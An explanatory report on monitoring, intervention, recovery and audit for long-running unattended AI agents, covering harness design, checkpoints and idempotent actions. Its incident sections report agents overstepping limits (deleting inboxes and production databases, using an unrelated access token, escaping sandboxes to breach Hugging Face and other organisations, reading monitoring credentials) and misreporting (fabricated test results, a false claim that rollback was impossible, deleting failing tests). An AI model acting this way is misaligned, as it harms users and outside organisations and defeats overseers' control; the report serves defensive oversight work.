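# Overseeing long-running, unattended AI agents: monitoring, intervention, recovery and audit in agent harnesses

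## What is an agent harness, and what changes when nobody is watching it?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works towards a goal by using tools. It might read files, run programs, search the web or send messages, and each result shapes what it does next. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The agent harness is the software that turns some of that text into actions, and it includes all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. It builds the model's input, executes the tools, stores the state of the work and decides whether to continue. Modular's *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from an AI software company, gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness." Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

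*Long-running Agents* (2026) reports that for about two years, people usually pictured an agent as a chat window with a user watching the text stream by. Harnesses now also let agents work overnight, take jobs from a queue or start on a schedule. An unattended run is any agent work that starts or continues with no person watching. It may use the same model, and often the same harness, as a watched run. But a user at the screen provides a good deal of oversight that nobody designed, and an unattended run lacks it unless someone builds a replacement.

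### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces it as Codex handles a user's small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

1. **Goal.** The user types the request. The harness places it at the end of a longer prompt, which already holds general instructions, a list of tools, the folders the agent may write to, the rules for asking permission and the current directory.
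2. **Model call.** The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns some reasoning and a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
3. **Tool call.** The harness runs the command and captures its output.
4. **Result.** The harness appends the request and the output to the prompt.
5. **Next call.** The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which now has the file's contents and can request an edit. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool request. The harness then hands control back to the user.

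The request in step 2 has no effect until the harness runs the tool. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* (2026 lecture slides) divides each step into three layers: the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. So whoever controls what happens between steps 2 and 3 can see an action before it happens and refuse it.

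A hook is a fixed point in the harness where outside code or a person can observe, block or change what happens next. A hook just before a tool call could reject any command that writes outside the project folder. A hook after an edit can run checks, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* gives the example of a check that tests whether new code violates the boundaries between a program's modules. The harness's control is incomplete. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

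The stopping rule in step 5 of this basic loop is weak because the model's own message ends the work and nothing checks whether the diagram exists. Modular lists false reports of completion, endless repetition and errors with no traceable cause among the predictable failures of a model without a deliberately built harness. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, which is one reason some harnesses use a separate agent to evaluate it. A user at the screen can open the README and check for the diagram, but in an unattended run the next job may build on a diagram that doesn't exist.

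Changing the harness code can also change results a great deal, even when the model stays the same. The UT Austin slides report that LangChain, a maker of agent software, raised one coding agent's score from 52.8 to 66.5 on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Its changes included detecting repeated commands and requiring a verification pass before the agent could declare a task done.

One request can set off many turns of the loop. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026) summarises production data in which each user message led to an average of 6.6 model calls, and the agent initiated 87% of all calls. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded their own everyday use of Claude Code and Codex and counted about 430,000 tool calls in roughly 4,300 sessions, or about 100 per session. A person who approved each call separately would make about 100 decisions per session, most of them trivial.

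### When the work outgrows the context window

Codex sends the whole history with every model call, so the prompt keeps growing. But every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at once, including its own reply. Developers measure this window in tokens, the small units into which software splits text. Even a window of a million tokens fills up, and *Long-running Agents* notes that the quality of a model's work declines well before then.

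A session, meaning one continuing piece of agent work, may therefore span many context windows and several computer processes. Harnesses carry the work from one window or process to the next in three main ways, and many combine them.

Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a summary. When the token count in Codex passes a threshold, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction manually, and the model wrote the summary in ordinary text. Codex now compacts automatically, and Bolin explains that the new list includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. A person can't read that item to check what was kept. Compaction does lose information, sometimes including limits the user set at the start.

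A harness can instead clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a handoff file. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an early version of this design, and compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. An initializer agent ran once. It expanded a brief request, such as a clone of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passed its tests. It also set up a progress file, a start-up script and a repository in Git, a system that tracks versions of code. The harness then started a coding agent over and over, each time with an empty context window. Each one read the progress notes, took on one feature, ran tests, saved its changes and left a note for the next. (Anthropic calls each of these starts a session; on the wider definition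 above, the whole build is one session.)

Some details of the design were meant to protect the files from the agents. The prompt told coding agents that removing or editing tests was unacceptable, because agents often delete a failing test to make the failure go away. The team kept the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models overwrote JSON less often than loosely formatted text. The conference series AI Engineer says in its summary of the design that JSON does not prevent destructive edits.

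The fresh starts were partly meant to address Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic found that compaction alone did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so the company dropped the resets in a later harness and returned to one continuous session with automatic compaction. That made sense for performance, but people can also read handoff files the next morning, so a harness designer should check whether anyone relies on them before removing them because the model no longer needs them.

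The third approach keeps a log outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness records each event in a session, including model calls, tool calls and results, in an append-only log, where old entries can't be changed. The harness can fetch any part of the log and return it to the model's context. Compaction alone requires choosing irreversibly what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. The log preserves the original, so compaction shortens only what the model sees. A new process can also use the log to take over after a crash.

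Progress notes and event logs give overseers very different evidence. The agent writes its own progress notes, so if it wrongly believes it has finished, it will report that the work is done. An event log contains what passed through the harness, whether or not the agent thought it worth mentioning.

### Three meanings of "long-running"

People use "long-running" for quite different situations, and each one removes the watching person in its own way.

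One is hours of continuous work. According to *Long-running Agents*, Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests in 2025, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer could check it. The difficulty for an overseer here is that the agent is always doing something and produces far too much to read.

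Another kind of long run lasts weeks and consists mostly of waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The agent works in short bursts between long pauses. Prakash states that "long horizon" in this sense has nothing to do with how long an agent can work without interruption. Such an agent is normally silent for long periods, so it is hard to tell whether it has stalled or is just waiting. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise its price or fail to answer.

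The remaining meaning is repeated scheduled runs. For example, an agent might start every few hours, add to its stored notes and raise an alert when a number crosses a threshold. Each run may last only a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found a cluster of this kind, in which agents routinely checked the health of computer systems. Claude, which did the scoring, gave the cluster 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. No user is present even at the start of a scheduled run, so nobody is there to notice if it fails to start or if it stopped being needed months ago.

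### How long agents work without help

Most agent work is still short. In Anthropic's study, the median turn in Claude Code, from the moment the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, as well as capability. These figures cover interactive use, so we can infer little from them about runs that start with nobody present.

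*Agentic Coding in the Wild* reports a similar pattern for whole sessions, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and a mean of 62.6 minutes, because a few very long sessions raise the average. A session can include several messages from the user, so not all of that time is unaided work.

Other widely quoted figures measure how hard a task is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours, though the model itself might take 20 minutes or two days.

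Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure needs the same caution, because a model estimated the hours and the sample was 0.1% of individual users who had allowed training on their queries. Still, people are clearly delegating large pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which summarises a study by OpenAI and Duke University, describes users who delegate multi-hour tasks and run several agents at once. Someone running several agents cannot watch every step each one takes.

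The upper limit of models' abilities is now hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not determine an upper limit for the model. METR judged that the model probably still could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

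### What a person at the screen supplies

In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in his software, then left his computer. When he came back a few minutes later, he saw a browser window open and navigate to the faulty dialog (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*). He had not told the agent to use browser automation and did not think it could. The agent did no harm, and Willison was fascinated, but he found out what it was doing only because he happened to look at the screen.

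Most obviously, a user who is present sees each step the agent takes. Anthropic's usage study gives some idea of what else the user contributes. In the study, Claude classified 500,000 instances of people interrupting Claude Code. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, which requires someone who remembers what the work was for. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in another 5%, the person changed the requirements partway through.

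The study also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That interpretation is fair for interactive work, but in an unattended run nobody is watching either, so both forms of supervision are lost. Nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The harness can only hold such a question until someone returns or let the agent guess.

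An unattended harness has to supply each of these deliberately. Since nobody sees each step, it needs a stream of events that a person or program checks. It also needs to store the original intention outside the context window, so that compaction cannot gradually erase it.

Monitoring needs a separate check for silence, because a dead process can't send an alert. Anthropic ran into this problem with an early version of its hosted service, which kept the harness, the log and the working files in one container (an isolated software environment). A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held the customer's data.

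Stopping an unattended agent requires a control that works away from the agent's own terminal. Because no user was watching, there also has to be a record of what happened that someone can review in reasonable time. *Long-running Agents* lists checking 24 hours of autonomous activity as an unsolved problem, and suggests that test results, saved code changes and short briefings make it more manageable than reading raw logs.

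These replacements perform four tasks. Monitoring means observing an agent's activity or inactivity and detecting trouble. Intervention means approving, redirecting, pausing or ending the work. Recovery means returning the work to a sound state after a crash or mistake so that it can continue. Audit means establishing afterwards what happened, why, and on whose authority. Both monitoring and recovery depend on the user's memory of the original intention, which is the standard for judging a step and for deciding which earlier state is worth returning to.

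The tasks also depend on one another. An alert is of little use unless someone who receives it can stop the agent. Stopping an agent halfway through changing files leaves them half changed, so an intervention often makes recovery necessary. And if recovery overwrites the evidence of what went wrong, nobody can audit the failure afterwards.

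## What has gone wrong in unattended runs, and how late did people notice?

In the best-documented agent failures of 2025 and 2026, people took between a few minutes and about seven months to notice the problem. Those who lost their own data usually found out quickly, because something they relied on had stopped working. People took longest to notice when agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

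In some of these runs, a person was at the keyboard or reading messages on a phone. These runs still matter for unattended work because they show which parts of monitoring, intervention, recovery and audit can fail even with someone nearby.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work around the clock on its user's behalf. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was running it on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction to wait.

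Her screenshot of the chat shows the agent posting its commands as it went. One was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the process there.

Yue is the source for nearly all of this. The screenshot that supports the times and the ignored messages is hers, and so is the diagnosis of a lost instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another post in which she is less sure of that diagnosis. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

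The size of the loss is also uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts it at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. The posts Willison reproduced don't show whether Yue recovered any emails, though Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

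Monitoring worked, since Yue saw the commands while the agent was still running them. Intervention failed twice, because her approval rule existed only as text in the context window and her stop request was only another message to the model. A hook that held every delete command until she approved it would very plausibly have saved the inbox, because compaction can't remove a rule in the harness's code. A stop command that the harness itself carried out would at least have limited the damage. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Unless someone changes the harness, that promise is as vulnerable to compaction as her original instruction was.

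### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's business community, adds that the agent had reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

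When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that rollback was impossible. He later tried it anyway, and it worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that said rollbacks covered database changes. The agent's false answer therefore delayed a recovery that had been possible all along. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake should check the options on the platform itself.

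Intervention failed too, because the freeze didn't block anything. A hook that refused all changes to the live database would have prevented the loss. Replit went further and began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database can't reach the live one.

A deletion in April 2026 was harder to repair. Jer Crane describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS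 had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane contacted Railway's CEO within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His newest usable backup was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and the CEO were in touch.

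Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company had kept disaster backups at another site, but the way the agent deleted the volume made them look unavailable on screen. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

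Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so any effective control had to act before the request or make it reversible afterwards. A hook in Cursor might have worked, but it would have needed to recognise the danger in a web request sent from the command line. A filter looking only for familiar file-deletion commands would have let it through. The delay at Railway's end is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising the danger. Crane argues that instructions in a prompt are only advisory and that the services agents call must enforce the limits. His own case supports this, because both Cursor's rules and his project's rules told the agent not to do this kind of thing. Recovery also failed for two days, although the data was safe.

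An agent can also do damage while someone is watching. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* gives a detailed timeline of a deletion he watched happen. At about 10 pm on 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists what already exists, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

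While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which described his live course platform, replaced the new one without his noticing. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. This sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead. At around 11 pm he found the platform offline. The command had deleted 2.5 years of coursework and every automatic snapshot he could see. He paid for faster support from Amazon, whose staff found a copy he couldn't see. He got his data back about 24 hours after the deletion.

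An approval gate alone might not have prevented the deletion, because Grigorev had read the agent's proposal and agreed to it without seeing what the command would delete. A hook that listed the affected resources before asking for approval would have been more likely to stop it, since the list would have included the production database. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also has a backup restored automatically each day to check that it works.

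### OpenAI's evaluation runs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It ran the agents without its product safeguards, to find the limit of what the models could do. The agents' sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the internet, but agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

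OpenAI's August technical report shows what staff could see at each point and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation |
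| 5 July | A shared software service had failed the night before, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began to rebuild |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was working | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
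| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders investigated, and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials and account names matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw the first signs nearly eight weeks before anyone began stopping the runs, and the 27 June alert came 22 days before that point. Monitoring was far from perfect, but it produced warnings. The main failure was in intervention, because the people who received each warning either didn't stop the work or let it start again.

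The late-May observation also played no part in the July response. Two groups inside the company had come across the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident did not know about it. They treated the problem as a break-in at one service and repaired that service. Nobody assembled the earlier evidence when it was needed, and this audit failure undermined the recovery. The service was working again, but the same evaluation restarted with agents that still looked for ways out. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart.

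Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The person on call on 27 June had a harder decision than the table suggests. In a test of hacking skills, suspicious network activity is partly what the testers hope to see, so the alert alone didn't prove that anything had escaped. But a rule agreed in advance, such as stopping any run that reaches beyond its sandbox, would have removed the need for that judgement. OpenAI is now working out which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a run.

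The final response was slow, with five and a half hours passing between the alert on 19 July and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent that keeps running while people investigate it can threaten the tools they are using to monitor it.

Hugging Face did better. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) says Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two security teams made contact. Both companies could replace credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild its servers. But agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which a rollback cannot undo.

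Some evidence suggests that a hook would have helped. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its products on a set of the agents' recorded runs, and it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI was testing its own system and already knew what to look for. A flag alone might also have changed little, since the people who received an alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue. The hook would have needed to hold the action or pause the run until someone with authority decided otherwise.

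### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar problems, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The search began on 23 July. That day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

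The search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports in its September assessment that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

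The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security systems removed it. In another, Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

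Monitoring failed for the whole length of these runs. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. Auditing did reveal it, but only because the company had kept the transcripts and another company's accident gave it a reason to read them. In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to explain the attacks, attributing them mainly to the models' belief that everything around them was simulated. But by September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on it.

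The most useful hook would probably have been a simple one that tried to reach the internet at the start of each run and blocked the run if it connected. This requires no judgement about the model's behaviour, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that block actions during the run, and they caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that screen risky actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied closely. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's claim that the run was a simulation.

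### What publicised failures cannot show

We can't estimate how often agents fail from these cases, because accounts like Yue's or Crane's don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the runs it reviewed were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and the harmful ones all took place in misconfigured environments from a single partner. The ratio is therefore of very little use for estimating how often an agent that sorts email or updates a website will fail.

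Publicity also depends on who was affected and how good a story it makes. Yue's loss of control over her inbox was newsworthy because she is an AI safety specialist, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Fortune (2026) retold Grigorev's mishap, which he had first described in his own newsletter. The AI Incident Database added Yue's case almost four months after the event, with one news report attached. The number of entries in such a database therefore partly reflects what journalists choose to cover and how quickly editors add cases.

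The publicised cases may also make recovery look easier than it usually is. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume through the same API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent was responsible. Crane, whose complaint had spread widely, got his data back. Two cases can't prove that he recovered it because of the attention, but they give reason to doubt that his recovery was typical.

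The known cases probably also understate how long failures can go unnoticed, because they exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet. People soon notice a missing database because it takes a website down. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of their break-ins only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them.

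## How does a harness resume after a crash, and what can go wrong?

Computers restart, connections drop and new software releases shut down running processes. If the chance of an interruption is p in each hour, independent of the other hours, a run of T hours has a 1 − (1 − p)^T chance of at least one interruption. With p at 1%, that is about 52% for a 72-hour run and more than 99% for a three-week run. The 1% is only an illustration, and real interruptions tend to cluster, but a harness for long runs has to be designed to handle them.

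Restarting from the beginning after every interruption becomes impractical for long runs. If the chance of an interruption is p in each hour, a task that needs T hours of work takes an average of ((1 − p)^(−T) − 1)/p hours to finish. At 1% an hour, 72 hours of work takes about 106 hours, and three weeks of work takes about 22 months. If the harness saves its progress every hour, the 72-hour job takes about 73 hours. Restarting from the beginning also repeats actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, such as sending emails or placing orders.

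### Checkpoints and replay

Harnesses have two main ways to resume. One is to restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state of the work.

1. At fixed points, such as the end of each task, the harness saves a checkpoint somewhere that will survive a crash.
2. The process crashes.
3. A new process loads the latest checkpoint.
4. It continues from there, and repeats any work the old process did after the save.

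The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much work the new process repeats. An example in the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saves a checkpoint every three turns. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, describes a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and then writes to a database. If the process crashes after sending the email, and the last checkpoint was saved before the tool started, the new process runs all three steps from the beginning and the recipient gets a second email.

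The other method is to replay an event log. Programmers call this durable execution, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains how it works.

1. Whenever the program completes a step that involves the outside world, such as a model call or a request to a supplier, the runtime (the software that runs the program) records the result.
2. The process crashes.
3. A new process runs the program again from the top.
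4. When the program reaches a step with a recorded result, the runtime returns that result and skips the step.
5. The first step without a recorded result runs for real, and the work continues from there.

In van Dongen's example, replay would skip the first two calls and make only the third. It also reuses the model's earlier decisions instead of calling the model again, since the model might decide differently the second time. For replay to work, the program must do exactly the same thing between recorded steps on every run. If it reads the clock or picks a random number without recording the result, the second run may take a different path and no longer match the log.

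Van Dongen writes for Restate, a company that makes a replay system, and her post treats checkpoints as the weaker method. Her three-call example is sound, though a developer could narrow the difference by saving a checkpoint after every call. Developers also can't rely on a product's description of its own method. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks, code libraries for building agents. One, LangGraph, correctly skipped completed tasks when a run had merely paused. But when Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's result, the new process ran the task again. Another, CrewAI, repeated completed work even though its documentation said it wouldn't. The safest way to find out what a harness does is to kill test runs at several points and count the emails or orders that result.

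Both methods also need something outside the process to notice the crash and start a replacement because, as van Dongen points out, a library inside the process dies with it. The count of failed attempts must also survive the crash. If it is kept only in memory, it resets to zero each time, and a harness that should stop after three attempts may keep trying all night.

### How Anthropic's Managed Agents recovers

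The early version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, kept the harness, the session log and the working files in a single container. This made it hard to debug, and when a container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three so that each could fail without taking down the others.

The session log now sits outside both the harness and the container. As the agent works, the harness adds each event to the log by calling `emitEvent(id, event)`, so nothing inside the harness needs to survive a crash. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event. It can also call `getEvents()` to fetch a chosen part of the log, such as the events leading up to a particular moment.

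The container is now only a sandbox for running commands and editing files. The harness calls it like any other tool, through `execute(name, input)`, which returns text. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. If Claude decides to retry, `provision({resources})` can set up a new container from a standard recipe. Sessions that don't need a container no longer wait for one, and the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%.

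This design recovers the record of the agent's work more completely than the work itself. A standard recipe can rebuild the container as it was at the start, but files the agent has written since then survive only if they were copied elsewhere. The log can also end with a request that has no result, in which case the new harness cannot determine from the log whether the requested action happened.

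### The order that may or may not exist

Consider the purchasing agent from the first section, which reorders parts for a manufacturer. Suppose its manager has approved the price of 500 bearings.

1. The log records the approval.
2. The harness sends the order to the supplier.
3. The supplier's system creates the order and replies.
4. The harness crashes before it can record the reply.
5. A new harness reads the log, finds an approval and no order, and orders another 500 bearings.

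The manufacturer will receive 1,000 bearings, even though every part of the system has followed its instructions. The same thing can happen without a crash if the supplier's reply gets lost on the network. Lecture slides from UT Austin give an example involving a pull request, which is a proposal to change a software project. The programmer's computer reported a network timeout, but the server had already created pull request 88. The slides call the time between the server's action and the caller's record of it the "window of vulnerability."

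Recording the order before sending it causes the opposite mistake. If the harness crashes between the two steps, its replacement finds the order in the log and skips it, so the bearings never come. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) tested 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the record. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 of the 96, and recording first did so in 93. Switching the two steps therefore doesn't solve the problem, though these figures don't show how often crashes cause trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers placed every failure at the worst moment. A database can guarantee that two changes happen together or not at all, but that guarantee doesn't cover this purchase, because the supplier's system is outside the buyer's database.

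The best remedy is usually a stable request identifier. The harness attaches a unique label to the order, and the supplier's system stores that label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the supplier returns the original result instead of creating a second order. This makes the order idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The payment company Stripe, for example, accepts such a label in its `Idempotency-Key` field.

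The label only works if the second request carries the same one, and a model may not reproduce it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. When they restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, the model wrote a new reference number and the bank accepted a second payment. This happened in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Setting the model to its least random mode wouldn't guarantee identical text, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

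Ordinary harness code should therefore create the identifier and save it with the complete order before sending anything. The new harness can then resend exactly the same order. If it instead asks the model to write the order again, the model may change the quantity or supplier as well as the identifier.

The service must also handle the identifier correctly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a shopping protocol that requires an identifier in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the interface for agents' tools. In the paper's model, repeating a purchase without the identifier can repeat both the payment and the order. In a draft of another protocol, the server adds a charge to the running total before it replies, so it can count the charge twice if the reply is lost and the request is retried. The researchers' version fixes this by having the server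 save the identifier, the cost and the result in a single step.

Some suppliers don't support identifiers, but their systems let customers search existing orders. The harness can write its own marker in the order's notes and look for that marker before trying again. UT Austin's slides recommend matching the marker exactly, since a search for something similar might find a colleague's order or last week's abandoned attempt. Applied to the bearings, the search has three possible results:

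- The harness finds one order with the right marker and the right contents. It records that order and continues.
- It finds the marker on an order with different contents, perhaps 50 bearings where it asked for 500. Something has happened that the plan didn't allow for, so it stops and asks a person.
- It finds nothing. It can order again, but only if an empty result reliably means that no order exists. If the supplier takes an hour to list new orders, the harness has to wait and search again.

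The slides also advise saving a receipt for every settled action, but treating it as a hint about what exists rather than proof. The supplier may have cancelled the order after the receipt was saved.

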